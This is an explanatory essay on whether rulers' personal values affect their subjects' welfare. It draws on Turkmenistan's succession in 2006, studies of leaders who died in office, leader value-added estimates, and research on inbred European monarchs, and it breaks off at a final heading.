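# How much a ruler's personal values affect the welfare of the ruled

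## What it would mean for a ruler's values to matter

Historians, philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how much it matters to ordinary people who rules them. A narrower question is how much their welfare depends on the ruler's values. A ruler's values are what he or she wants for its own sake, and they include how much weight he or she gives to subjects' welfare. Welfare consists chiefly of income, health, freedom from violence and political freedom, which can change independently. The question matters most for autocrats, meaning rulers whom no competitive election can remove, because they face fewer constraints on acting as they wish.

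A succession in Turkmenistan, a gas-rich former Soviet republic of about five million people, shows why it is hard to tell from events how much a ruler's values matter. Saparmurat Niyazov ran the country for 21 years, until he died of heart failure in December 2006. *The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) describes what he did to its medical system. In January 2004 he signed a decree to dismiss 15,000 health workers, about a third of the medical workforce, and replace them with untrained conscripts. A year later he ordered every hospital outside the capital to close, though after foreign protests officials only partly carried out the order. He also cut compulsory schooling from ten years to nine, and in early 2006 he took away the pensions of some 100,000 people.

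His successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, had been his health minister. Within months the new president restored the pensions and the tenth school year, according to *Turkmenistan*, Human Rights Watch's review of the events of 2007. Sebastien Peyrouse adds in *Berdymukhammedov's Turkmenistan* that provincial hospitals reopened. But political freedom hardly changed. Human Rights Watch still counted the country among the most repressive in the world, with a blacklist that barred probably thousands of people from travelling abroad.

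Niyazov may have cared little for the old and the sick, and his successor may have cared somewhat more. The succession alone doesn't establish this, because a change of ruler changes several things at once.

### Five explanations of a good or bad reign

A reign can go well or badly because of the ruler's values, ability, incentives or information, or because of circumstances that neither the ruler nor the court chose. Observers often confuse these causes, and rulers sometimes encourage the confusion.

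Niyazov's values help explain why he cancelled the pensions. His stated reason was that the national pension fund had run short of cash, according to *Pension Reform Falls Short of Expectations*, a report by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Such a shortage could have forced the decision whatever his values were. But the International Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov* found that most of the money from gas and oil exports was going into off-budget and offshore accounts that he controlled. The fund was therefore short at least partly because of where he preferred the money to go.

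Ability is how well a ruler achieves what he or she wants, whatever that is. A lack of ability, in this broad sense, can look like a lack of goodwill. The German sociologist Max Weber writes in *Bureaucracy* that Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur. Anyone who judged Frederick by the condition of his peasants might wrongly think that he did not mind serfdom. Ability can also make subjects worse off, because a ruler who wants to steal from them will take more if he is competent. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) leaves open whether leaders can actively promote growth or merely obstruct it through theft, corruption and war. Decent intentions would be nearly enough if leaders can only obstruct growth, but if they can promote it, subjects need a ruler who is also good at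 the job.

Incentives are the hardest to separate from values, because both appear as motives. Berdymukhammedov's pension reform looks kind, but RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, reported at the time that it was also part of his election platform. He hardly needed the votes, since only candidates of the ruling party could stand, but an autocrat a few weeks into the job has good reason to win goodwill. He had also been health minister while Niyazov was cutting the health service. Niyazov's death changed Berdymukhammedov's position but probably did little to change his values. The record is equally consistent with a decent man who was finally free to act and an ambitious man who did what each post rewarded.

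A ruler's treatment of his people also depends on what he knows. In 2004 the Turkmen health ministry reportedly forbade doctors to mention diseases such as cholera, measles and hepatitis, even on death certificates. Official figures put infant mortality at 14.1 per 1,000 live births, while Rechel and McKee cite an estimate of 81 by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. A president who believed his own statistics would have thought that infants were dying at about a sixth of the estimated rate. Outsiders who see only the neglect can't tell whether a ruler is ignorant or indifferent. Ignorance only partly excuses Niyazov, because his own government punished people for reporting bad news, but other rulers can also be misinformed. Weber argues that an absolute monarch depends on officials alone for information, whereas a constitutional king can also learn from public criticism.

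Finally, a ruler's luck can be mistaken for merit. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) cites studies finding that American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and that coups are rarer when growth is high. Lucky rulers therefore tend to last longer, and a list of long and prosperous reigns will include a disproportionate number of them. Bad luck can likewise be mistaken for bad rule. Turkmenistan's health indicators, for example, were already among the worst in the Soviet Union before independence, and Niyazov inherited them.

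### A simple model

A small model helps to keep these explanations apart. Suppose that a ruler chooses policies so as to make this sum as large as possible:

own ends + *a* × subjects' welfare

while keeping enough support to stay in power. "Own ends" covers whatever else the ruler wants: palaces, conquest, a place in history, the triumph of a doctrine. The weight *a* expresses how much the subjects' welfare counts for its own sake. At *a* = 0 the ruler is indifferent to them, and below zero the ruler will give something up to hurt them. Values are the content of the own ends together with *a*. Incentives enter through the need for support, and through anything that ties the ruler's own ends to the subjects' prosperity. Ability and information determine how closely results match intentions, and circumstances set what is possible to begin with.

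An invented example shows how little one can infer about *a* from a ruler's conduct. A ruler has 100 units of gas money, spends *h* on clinics and keeps the rest. Welfare is 20√*h*, so each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The ruler maximises 100 − *h* + 20*a*√*h* by choosing *h* = 100*a*². An indifferent ruler (*a* = 0) spends nothing, a ruler with *a* = 0.5 spends 25, and a ruler with *a* = 1 spends all 100.

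Now take away the gas. This ruler lives off a tax on what subjects produce, and healthier subjects produce more, so that revenue is 10√*h*. Even at *a* = 0 it pays to spend 25, the amount that makes 10√*h* − *h* largest. A selfish ruler who needs healthy taxpayers and a half-benevolent ruler with gas wells build the same clinics, and nobody who sees only the clinics can tell the two apart. (The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of selfish rule on this stake in what subjects produce.)

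The need for consent can also hide differences between rulers' values. If spending less than 25 in the gas state would set off a revolt, every ruler with *a* between 0 and 0.5 spends exactly 25. Without that threat, their spending would range from 0 to 25. So in the model, a ruler's values matter most when the ruler has little need of the subjects.

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, holds that all genuine rule rests on a minimum of voluntary submission, and nearly always on a staff who carry out orders. A leader with what he calls charismatic authority, whom people follow for seemingly exceptional personal gifts, is likely to lose that authority if the followers go too long without benefit. Chinese emperors, for example, had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and sometimes had to abdicate. But Weber also says that where the chief and his guards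 share an interest and everyone else is helpless, the ruler can stop even pretending to be legitimate. He then needs the consent only of a small winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler with *a* = 0 will look after them and may neglect the rest.

The model treats *a* as fixed, which is a convenience. Years in office may well change what a person cares about.

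### When the effect of a leader is visible

A leader effect is the part of a change in a country's outcomes caused by who the leader is. Jones and Olken give three necessary conditions for detecting one: leaders must have some power over the outcome, they must differ enough that changing the leader changes the result, and the difference must be large compared with the country's ordinary fluctuations.

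Their algebra makes this exact. Compare average growth in the *T* years before a change of leader with average growth in the *T* years after it. The variance of the difference between the two averages, a measure of how widely it scatters from case to case, has two parts:

2θ²σ²(1 − ρ) + 2*s*²/*T*

The first part comes from leaders. θ is how much a leader's quality affects growth, σ is the spread of quality among leaders, and ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. The second part is noise, where *s* is the size of the yearly fluctuations. The first part is zero if leaders have no effect on growth (θ = 0). It is also zero if successors have the same quality as their predecessors (ρ = 1), however large each leader's effect is. If *s* is large enough, leaders' effect on growth exists but can't be detected amid the noise.

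Jones reports that the correlation between a country's average growth in one decade and in the next is only about 0.3, so a good decade is a weak predictor of the next. This noise makes leader effects harder to detect, but it is also a reason to suspect that they exist, because leaders change abruptly while geography and culture change far too slowly to explain such swings.

A failure to find an effect therefore doesn't show that rulers lack power. Niyazov had power over political freedom in Turkmenistan, but it barely changed when he died because the regime promoted one of its own. A positive finding is ambiguous too. "Quality" in the formula is a single number that combines goodwill and competence, so even a large leader effect doesn't show how much of it comes from values.

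### Great men and historical forces

People argued over whether rulers meet these conditions long before anyone had data. The Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle took the most extreme position in his 1840 lectures, excerpted as *The Great Man Theory of History*, where he said that world history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here." To critics who called such men products of their time, he replied that past ages had often badly needed a great man and gone to ruin because none came.

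Tolstoy, in *War and Peace* (1869), denied that rulers have this power. He argued that Napoleon could invade Russia in 1812 only because a vast number of soldiers consented to march, and that a French corporal's willingness to serve a second term was as much a cause of the war as anything Napoleon decided. He called a king "history's slave" and great men labels that people attach to events. His argument shows that Napoleon's order was not sufficient by itself, but not that it made no difference. One corporal's refusal would have left the army one man smaller, but without Napoleon's order, as Tolstoy himself grants, there would have been no war.

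Karl Marx thought the limits came from inherited conditions. "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please," he wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), his account of how Napoleon's nephew seized power in France. In a later preface, Marx complained that Victor Hugo had made the nephew look great by treating the coup as one man's violent act. Marx himself argued that the class struggle had allowed a "grotesque mediocrity" to play the hero.

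His collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of 1894, that without Napoleon another man would have filled the place, because a substitute has always turned up when one was needed, as with Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. This is weak evidence because it counts only the occasions when somebody turned up. When nobody did, there was no name to list, a point Carlyle had made half a century earlier. Engels also concedes that the substitute may be "good or bad" and may arrive only in the long run, but whether he is good or bad is most of what matters to the people living under him. Still, if leaders are replaceable, a country should carry on much as before when chance removes one, and economists have since tested this prediction using leaders who died in office.

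Weber stands between the camps. Jones and Olken read him as saying that individuals can matter a great deal, but only where institutions are weak, and their own results support this view. His types of authority suggest why. Under legal authority, people obey the office and its rules, whoever holds it. The German chancellor Bismarck had spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and he was surprised to see them carry on untroubled after he resigned. Under traditional authority, people obey the person, but custom binds that person too. Under charismatic authority, there are no formal rules or career officials and the leader's word decides, so a ruler's values can matter most there. Frederick's failure with the serfs is a warning that even a ruler with no parliament to contend with can be constrained, since his own civil service was enough to stop him.

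### Growth as a measure of welfare

Most statistical work on national leaders measures their effect on economic growth, partly because growth figures are widely available. Jones and Olken could assemble them for 130 countries. Growth is also a demanding test. A leader might easily change a tariff or a budget without affecting the whole economy, so an effect on growth is hard to dismiss.

Growth is still an incomplete measure of welfare. The World Health Organization put life expectancy in Turkmenistan at 60 years in 2003, the lowest in Europe and Central Asia, although most of its Central Asian neighbours had a much lower income per head, as Rechel and McKee point out. In the same year, an estimated 58 per cent of the population lived below the national poverty line, while Niyazov reportedly controlled a fund of three billion dollars at a bank in Frankfurt. National income includes gas revenue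 regardless of who receives it, and leaves out arrests and travel bans. Restoring a pension does not directly raise national income either, because a pension only transfers money. Growth figures also come from national statistical offices, and a government that hides infant deaths may exaggerate its output too.

Growth is also a limited test of whether a ruler's values matter, because it is the part of welfare that a selfish ruler has the strongest reason to supply. A richer country yields more tax and pays for a bigger army, so a ruler with *a* = 0 may want growth almost as much as a benevolent one does. The same ruler has much less reason to want a free press, or good medical care for people too old to work. Differences in values, if they have any effect, should show up more clearly there than in the growth rate.

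## Leaders who died in office, 1945 to 2000

Economists have better evidence on whether rulers affect growth than on whether they affect any other part of welfare, and much of it comes from leaders' deaths in office. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence because the economy helps cause them. If a recession leads voters or generals to remove a president, and the economy then recovers as it would have anyway, growth will look better under the new president even if neither president affected it.

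*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020), a study of about 1,100 national leaders since 1950, found that when a country's growth was one percentage point lower, the probability that its leader changed in the same year was half a percentage point higher. Some of this link may reflect the effect of leader changes on growth, since a change of leader can itself disrupt an economy. Whichever way the effect runs, a simple comparison of growth before and after a change of leader will mislead.

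Jones and Olken studied only leaders who died in office of illness or in an accident, because such deaths depend much less on the growth rate. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because assassins may be reacting to the state of the country. They also excluded 15 without growth figures for the years around the death, and five who died so soon after another leader of the same country that the two cases overlapped, which left 57. Heart disease was the most common cause of death. The accidents included an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving and a prime minister of Ceylon whose horse threw him.

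They also checked whether the timing of the deaths was unrelated to the economy. Neither growth nor changes in consumption, investment or trade helped predict the year in which a leader would die. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise broadly similar, so the evidence comes mostly from rulers near the end of their lives.

### Mozambique and the other deaths

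One of the 57 was Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash near Maputo in 1986. He had led the Frelimo guerrilla movement and became president of Mozambique in 1975, when he set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land. Most of the Portuguese settlers fled, and a new guerrilla war began. Income per head shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year during his eleven years in power, enough to cut it by more than half. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the insurgents. From Machel's death to 2000, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year.

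A single case can't show that growth improved because Chissano replaced Machel. The war might have ended around then anyway, and growth in poor countries often swings sharply for no obvious reason. Growth also hardly changed after many of the other deaths. The test of whether leaders affect growth is whether the changes after all these deaths, taken together, are larger than chance would produce.

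Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with average growth in the five years after it. They left out the year of the death to exclude the immediate upheaval, and they removed worldwide ups and downs. They then squared each change, so that a fall counts as much as a rise, and divided it by the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce on average. The mean of these ratios is called *J*. If leaders make no difference, growth will still fluctuate after a death, but *J* should be close to 1.

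*J* was 1.312, so the squared changes were 31 per cent larger than usual. If leaders had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. A second test, which assumes less about how growth fluctuates, ranks the change after each death among all the other five-year changes in the same country's history and checks whether extreme changes follow deaths unusually often. The probability of so extreme a result by chance was under 2 per cent. When Jones and Olken kept only the 47 leaders who had been in office for at least two years, and so had time to affect the economy, the probabilities fell to 4 per cent and 0.4 per cent respectively.

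As a check, the study repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier than he did. It found no unusual change in growth around these false dates.

### The size of the effect

The variance formula that shows when a leader effect is visible can also turn *J* into an estimate of its size. Since *J* compares the whole variance, from leaders and noise together, with the noise alone, its expected value is

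*J* = 1 + *T*θ²σ²(1 − ρ)/*s*²

Rearranging gives the effect on growth of one standard deviation of leader quality:

θσ = *s* × √[(*J* − 1) / (*T*(1 − ρ))]

A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. If leader quality follows a bell curve, a leader one standard deviation above the average is better for growth than about five leaders in six. In these countries yearly growth has a standard deviation *s* of 0.060, or six percentage points, and *T* is five years. With ρ set to zero, one standard deviation of leader quality adds 0.060 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points, to yearly growth. Over twenty years, that would leave a country about a third richer.

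Setting ρ to zero assumes that each new leader is a random draw from the pool of possible leaders, whatever the last one was like. That is often false. When François Duvalier of Haiti died in 1971, for example, his son succeeded him. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, a change of leader shows only part of the effect, so the true effect is larger than the calculation suggests. With ρ at 0.5, the same *J* implies about 2.1 points a year. The effect would be smaller only if good and bad leaders tended to alternate. Jones and Olken calculate that even in the extreme case, where each leader is the exact opposite of the last, one standard deviation would make a difference of about one point.

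On average, though, growth barely changed after these deaths, falling by 0.10 points. This is compatible with a large leader effect. If growth rises by two points after half of all deaths and falls by two points after the other half, the average change is zero even though every leader mattered. Deaths replaced good leaders with worse ones about as often as they replaced bad leaders with better ones. The dead leader's age and time in office did not help predict whether growth would rise or fall. After a leader's death, growth was likely to change by more than usual, but there was no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

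### Autocrats and democrats

Jones and Olken split the deaths by type of regime, using a standard score of how democratic each country was in the year before its leader died. Among the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.621, which means that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality corresponds to a difference of 2.1 percentage points in annual growth. Among the 22 democrats, *J* was 1.000, so growth changed no more than usual after their deaths.

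They also split the autocrats by whether their regimes had political parties, and all the leaders by how rich their countries were in 1960. The table gives the results of their ranking test. A low probability means that the changes in growth would be hard to explain if leaders made no difference.

| Leaders who died in office | Number of deaths | Probability of so extreme a result by luck |
|---|---|---|
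| Autocrats | 29 | 4% |
| Democrats | 22 | 11% |
| Autocrats without political parties | 9 | 0.1% |
| Autocrats with political parties | 15 | 60% |
| Leaders of the poorest third of countries | 15 | 26% |
| Leaders of the middle third | 24 | 10% |
| Leaders of the richest third | 15 | 4% |

The contrast between autocrats with and without parties is the most striking, and it suggests that a ruling party can constrain an autocrat even when no rival party may compete with it. Jones and Olken found a similar contrast between autocrats with and without a legislature. These groups are very small, however, and dividing 57 deaths in enough ways will produce some striking differences by chance. I would put more weight on the overall pattern, in which fewer constraints go with larger leader effects, than on any one row.

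The poorest countries are an exception to this pattern. Most of their leaders in the sample were autocrats, yet their deaths had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken suggest that these states may be too weak to carry out what a leader wants. If so, a ruler needs both a working state and freedom from rivals before his wishes can much affect the economy.

The result for democrats may partly reflect how democracies replace a leader who dies. The same party usually chooses the successor, often from the same cabinet, so ρ may be close to 1, which would make any effect hard to detect.

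Jones and Olken also looked for the policies through which leaders affect growth. The clearest result was for inflation, which changed unusually after autocrats died but not after democrats did. A ruler who controls the central bank can print money, so monetary policy is a plausible way for one person's decisions to affect the whole economy. They found no convincing change in government spending, trade or the amount of armed conflict, but wars are rare, and with conflict data for 55 deaths they could easily have missed an effect on conflict.

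### Which leaders were good for growth

Even if leaders matter this much, it is very hard to say which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings tried with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher whose class does well may be good, may have been lucky with that class, or may work at a school where every class does well. Similarly, Easterly and Pennings treat growth under a ruler as the sum of the leader's own effect, a lasting country effect from things such as institutions and geography, and yearly noise.

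Average growth during a leader's time in office, compared with growth in the region, is an obvious but inaccurate measure of the leader's effect. Easterly and Pennings tested it on simulated leaders whose true effects they had chosen. The measure was typically off by 3.22 percentage points, while assuming that every leader had no effect was off by only 1.50 points. An extra point of average growth predicted only 0.18 points of extra leader effect.

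A better method is shrinkage, which means giving the leader credit for only part of the growth. The right fraction is the share of the variance in growth records that comes from differences between leaders. In a simplified version that ignores the records of other leaders in the same country, it is

leader variance / (leader variance + country variance + noise variance/years in office)

A ruler's country might grow five percentage points a year faster than its region for ten years. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings use standard deviations of 1.5 points for leader effects, 1 point for country effects and 5 points for yearly noise. The share of the extra growth attributed to the ruler is then 1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5²/10), or 2.25/5.75, which is about 0.39. The best estimate of the ruler's contribution is 0.39 × 5, or about 2 points a year. The other three points are more likely due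 to luck or the country's lasting advantages.

Even the estimate of 2 points is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.39), or about 1.17 points, so there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect is between about −0.3 and 4.3 points. Because this range includes zero, a decade of very fast growth is not quite enough to show that the ruler did any good. If he sustained that growth for twenty years, the fraction would rise from 0.39 to a half, and the range would be about 0.4 to 4.6 points, which excludes zero.

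A ruler's effect on growth is harder to estimate when he stays for decades, because the full method estimates the country effect from growth under the country's other leaders, and there are few of them. Paul Biya of Cameroon, for example, accounts for about two-thirds of the years in his country's growth record, so it is hard to separate his effect from the country's.

Easterly and Pennings applied the full method to 646 leaders who had served at least three years and found effects on growth distinguishable from zero for only 44 of them, 26 positive and 18 negative. The highest estimate was for Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until he died in 1980. Income per head grew by an average of 9.6 per cent a year under him. Easterly and Pennings attribute 3.25 percentage points of that to him, with a range of about 1.3 to 5.2. His estimate is higher because he ruled for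 a fairly long time, growth elsewhere in Africa was mediocre at the time, and growth under later presidents of Botswana was slower, though still impressive.

Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president in 1991, is at the other end. The economy shrank by roughly 7, 8 and 15 per cent in the next three years, and his estimated effect is −3.5 points a year. But the economy collapsed largely because other countries imposed trade sanctions in response to the coup, and any other general who seized power the same way might have met the same response. The estimate therefore reflects the consequences of his coup and gives little idea of how he would have run an economy in normal conditions.

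Some other results are surprising. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the 18 bad leaders, partly because the method compares American growth with the rapid growth of western Europe at the time. Machel is not among the 18, although Chissano is among the 26 good leaders. Goukouni Oueddei of Chad is not among the 18 either. Income per head fell by an average of 16 per cent a year for three years under him, but growth in Chad is so erratic that even this could have been bad luck. Only 15 of the 44 leaders are among the 25 best or the 25 worst by average growth. The list also changes when Easterly and Pennings use other sources of growth data, so it would be rash to rely on any particular name.

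The method also credits leaders with the work of their subordinates, because it doesn't measure the two separately. Emílio Médici, the military president of Brazil in the early 1970s, is one of the 26 good leaders, but many people attribute the boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. Appointing a good minister is arguably part of being a good ruler, but that is different from having the right economic ideas oneself.

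*Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the journal version of the paper, calculated the ranges with a method less sensitive to statistical assumptions. It again found that relatively few leaders stand out and that many of those who do are surprises.

This is consistent with the evidence from deaths. Easterly and Pennings themselves estimate that one standard deviation of leader quality adds 1.33 points to annual growth, close to the earlier figure of 1.5. A researcher who pools hundreds of leaders can measure how much they differ in quality without being able to tell which ones are good or bad.

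They do raise a doubt about the contrast between autocracies and democracies. They put the standard deviation at 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a small gap compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Growth is also about twice as erratic in autocracies, which makes individual autocrats' effects harder to detect. Democrats made up 27 per cent of the leaders they studied but 36 per cent of the 44 who stood out. So autocrats probably vary more in their effect on growth, but perhaps by much less than the deaths alone suggest.

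### Shuffling the order of leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, criticised the study of deaths because it covers only 57 cases and because a sudden death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. Such disruption would change growth even if all leaders were equally good, and the test would wrongly count that change as a leader effect.

Jones and Olken had partly dealt with the second objection. When they left out one or two further years after each death, *J* stayed at about 1.3, although the ranking test became weaker. On average, growth rose slightly after the deaths of autocrats, where the effect was strongest, whereas disruption should lower it. But Berry and Fowler cite later research in which growth was 0.2 points lower on average in the five years after an unexpected death, so disruption may still account for part of the effect.

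Berry and Fowler's own test uses all changes of leader. It first measures how much of the variation in growth one can explain by knowing who was in power each year. This share is always misleadingly high. When they assigned American mayors to random stretches of time, the mayors still seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in city employment, although these random terms could not have affected it. They therefore compare the real share with the shares they get by repeatedly shuffling the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term the same. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the growth record better than most of the shuffled ones.

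A small invented example shows why. A country's economy grows by 4 and 5 per cent in two years under leader A, then by 1 per cent in one year under leader B. Differences between the leaders explain 94 per cent of the variation in growth, because A's two years are so alike. If B had instead served first and A had served the last two years, A's record would be 5 and 1 per cent, and the leaders would explain only 8 per cent. Luck could easily produce such a gap between the real and imagined orders in one country over three years, but it's unlikely to do so across many countries over decades.

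Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies, and that they do so more in autocracies than in democracies. This result is more credible because their test didn't show leader effects everywhere they applied it. They found that American state governors affect crime and public finances but not the overall economy, and they found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. Sports coaches had the largest effects.

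The weakness of this test is that it includes the ordinary changes of leader that the study of deaths was designed to avoid. If voters or generals remove leaders for recessions the leaders did not cause, the real order of leaders will fit the growth record differently from the shuffled orders even if leaders have no effect on growth. Berry and Fowler simulated this behaviour to the degree they saw it in the data and concluded that the resulting error was probably small. The two tests have different flaws, so it is reassuring that both show an effect that is larger among autocrats.

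### Assassinations that failed

All of this evidence concerns income. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) examines political freedom and violence, using the assassinations that the earlier study excluded. Attempts to kill a ruler are probably more common in troubled countries, but once an assassin has fired, chance plays a large part in whether the ruler lives. Countries where the attempt failed therefore show roughly what would have happened in the others if the ruler had survived.

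Jones and Olken report that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt, and that on average these moves lasted. Successful assassinations also changed the intensity of small-scale conflicts, whereas the earlier study found no unusual change in conflict after natural deaths.

So one person's survival can decide whether millions gain political freedom, although in most cases it evidently does not. This is a leader effect, but it may have little to do with differences in autocrats' values, because nearly all autocrats want to stay in power. A kind autocrat who survives an assassination attempt may delay democracy as much as a cruel one.

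### Ability, beliefs and values

The same difficulty affects the results on growth, because a leader's quality includes competence and beliefs about policy as well as goodwill. Machel may have nationalised the land because he thought it would help the peasants. Chissano, who belonged to the same party, may have turned to free markets because he cared more about ordinary Mozambicans, because he had different beliefs about economics, or because he had seen what eleven years of the old policies had done. Growth would have recovered in much the same way in each case.

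The result for inflation may reflect rulers' beliefs and ability more than their values. Few rulers want high inflation for its own sake. Some print money because they misunderstand the effects, and others because they lack the political skill to raise taxes. But a ruler may also print money to pay for a palace or a war, knowing that people with savings will bear the cost, in which case the inflation does reflect his values.

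Suppose an autocrat's quality is the sum of goodwill and other factors unrelated to it. If goodwill accounted for all the variance in quality, an increase of one standard deviation in goodwill would add the full 2.1 points of growth a year. If it accounted for a quarter of the variance, the effect would be half that, about one point, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If it accounted for a hundredth, the effect would be 0.2 points. The studies of deaths and of shuffled leaders are equally consistent with all three possibilities. To narrow the range, researchers need information about rulers other than their results, such as how able they were or where they grew up.

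## Europe's inbred monarchs, 1000 to 1800

Historians have judged the intelligence of kings for centuries, which provides a measure of rulers' quality that studies of modern growth lack. Jones and Olken had to infer a leader's quality from growth itself. In their study, illness determined when a president died, but a party or a junta often chose his successor, perhaps with the state of the economy in mind. Hereditary succession removes most of that choice, because a king's eldest son normally took the throne regardless of his ability.

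The economists Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, used this feature of monarchy to estimate how a ruler's ability affected the state. They compared 339 reigns in 13 states, from Portugal to Russia, between the tenth century and the end of the eighteenth.

### Woods's grades

The measure of rulers' ability comes from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who believed that talent and character run in families. In a 1906 book he graded hundreds of European royals for their mental and moral qualities. In a second book in 1913, he marked rulers plus, minus or in between for intellect alone. He also marked how each state fared during the reign, based on a dozen things, including its finances, army, commerce, law and order, and the general condition of the people. He judged the ruler clearly capable in 123 of the 339 reigns and clearly incapable in 128.

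States did better under rulers whom Woods thought able. Within the same state, a ruler one standard deviation higher in ability was associated with state performance 0.62 standard deviations better and territorial growth about 11 per cent higher. Woods gave the lowest mark for ability to periods without a monarch, such as Oliver Cromwell's rule in England, reasoning that the absent king must have been weak. The link became slightly stronger when Ottinger and Voigtländer, in the *Supplement to History's Masters*, left out these periods and others without a dynastic ruler, so this convention did not create it. The harder problem is that a historian who knows that a kingdom collapsed may judge its king incompetent for that reason.

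Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, because they needed something that made some kings abler than others but had no other connection with the fortunes of their states.

### The pedigree of Carlos II

A child inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that the two are identical because both descend from a single copy in a common ancestor. A high coefficient is dangerous because some harmful variants of genes take effect only when a child inherits two copies.

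Suppose a brother and sister have a child. The child's copy of a gene from the mother came from one of the child's two grandparents. There is a 50 per cent chance that the father's copy came from the same grandparent, and a 50 per cent chance that this grandparent gave both siblings the same copy. The coefficient of inbreeding is therefore 25 per cent. If the parents are an uncle and his niece, she may instead pass on a copy from her parent who is unrelated to him, which halves the coefficient to 12.5 per cent. For the child of first cousins, it halves again to 6.25 per cent.

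Carlos II, king of Spain from 1665 to 1700, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36 per cent. His father, Philip IV, had married his own sister's daughter, Mariana, and a child of an uncle and niece would have a coefficient of 12.5 per cent if they were not otherwise related. Mariana's father was also Philip's first cousin, which adds about three percentage points. Older marriages among the Habsburgs account for the rest, and all of Carlos's grandparents descended from Joanna and Philip I of Castile. Ottinger and Voigtländer call the 12.86 points beyond the uncle-niece figure "hidden" inbreeding.

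Carlos II began to talk at four, the age at which he became king, and to walk at eight. Woods called him an "imbecile" and described Spain in his reign as miserable, hungry and disordered. Carlos III, who took the throne in 1759, came from a different dynasty and had an inbreeding coefficient of only 3.9 per cent. Woods thought him efficient and well balanced, and Spanish finances and commerce improved under him. Comparing two kings so far apart in time proves little, because much else had changed in Spain. Ottinger and Voigtländer made the same kind of comparison across 238 reigns for which they had both Woods's grades and an inbreeding coefficient.

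Inbreeding isn't necessarily random, since a royal couple might marry within the family because their weak state needed an ally. Their son would then inherit both the inbreeding and the weak state. The hidden part of inbreeding is much closer to random. It came from marriages at least two generations before the reign, in family trees too complex for anyone at the time to work out, and biologists couldn't calculate the inbreeding coefficient correctly until 1921. Ottinger and Voigtländer also asked six historians of European monarchy whether nobles knew that inbreeding endangered their children, and none had come across any evidence that they did. The hidden part still isn't perfectly random, since a different spouse would have brought different ancestors.

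### The effects on states

The table shows the main estimates. One standard deviation of inbreeding is about four percentage points, or two-thirds of the difference between a child of first cousins and a child of unrelated parents.

| Outcome during a reign | Effect of one standard deviation more inbreeding | Effect of one standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.8 standard deviations |
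| Territory | −5% | +16% |
| Urban population | −4% | +14% |

One standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability grade by 0.314 standard deviations and the state's grade by 0.253. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, then one standard deviation more ability raised the state's grade by 0.253/0.314, or about 0.81 standard deviations. Using only hidden inbreeding gives nearly the same estimate for the state's grade and somewhat larger effects on territory and urban population, although these estimates are less precise.

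That "only" is a strong assumption, because inbreeding can also damage health and temperament. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three-quarters of the effect of inbreeding came through cognitive ability. Emotional stability and similar traits accounted for much less, and they found no evidence that height, strength, lifespan or number of children contributed. They call this analysis exploratory because they could measure each trait only roughly. If three-quarters is right, the same division gives about 0.6 instead of 0.81, which is still a large effect.

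Spain's rulers had an average inbreeding coefficient of 9.71 per cent, against 4.13 per cent in Prussia. Spain lost 7 per cent of its European territory between 1500 and 1790. The estimated effect of inbreeding implies that it would have gained 58 per cent if its rulers had been no more inbred than Prussia's. That figure is best taken as an illustration, because it compounds an average effect over 12 reigns and assumes that no rival would have stopped the expansion.

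A monarch's ability affected the state's performance only where the monarch was free to use it. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the constraints on each monarch from 1 to 7, using the years before the reign so that the ruler's own conduct could not affect the score. Among unconstrained rulers, an increase of one standard deviation in ability raised territory by about 14 per cent and urban population by about 16 per cent. Among those who faced substantial limits, the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. In England, the link between ability and performance was strong before 1600 and disappeared afterwards, as parliament gained power.

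This agrees with the modern finding that leaders matter less under constraints, but it rests on few cases, because only about 5 per cent of the reigns count as constrained. Ottinger and Voigtländer found a similar pattern when they measured constraints by the frequency of parliaments. The effect of a ruler's ability vanished where a parliament met in about half the years of a century.

### Woods's prejudices and the problem of conquest

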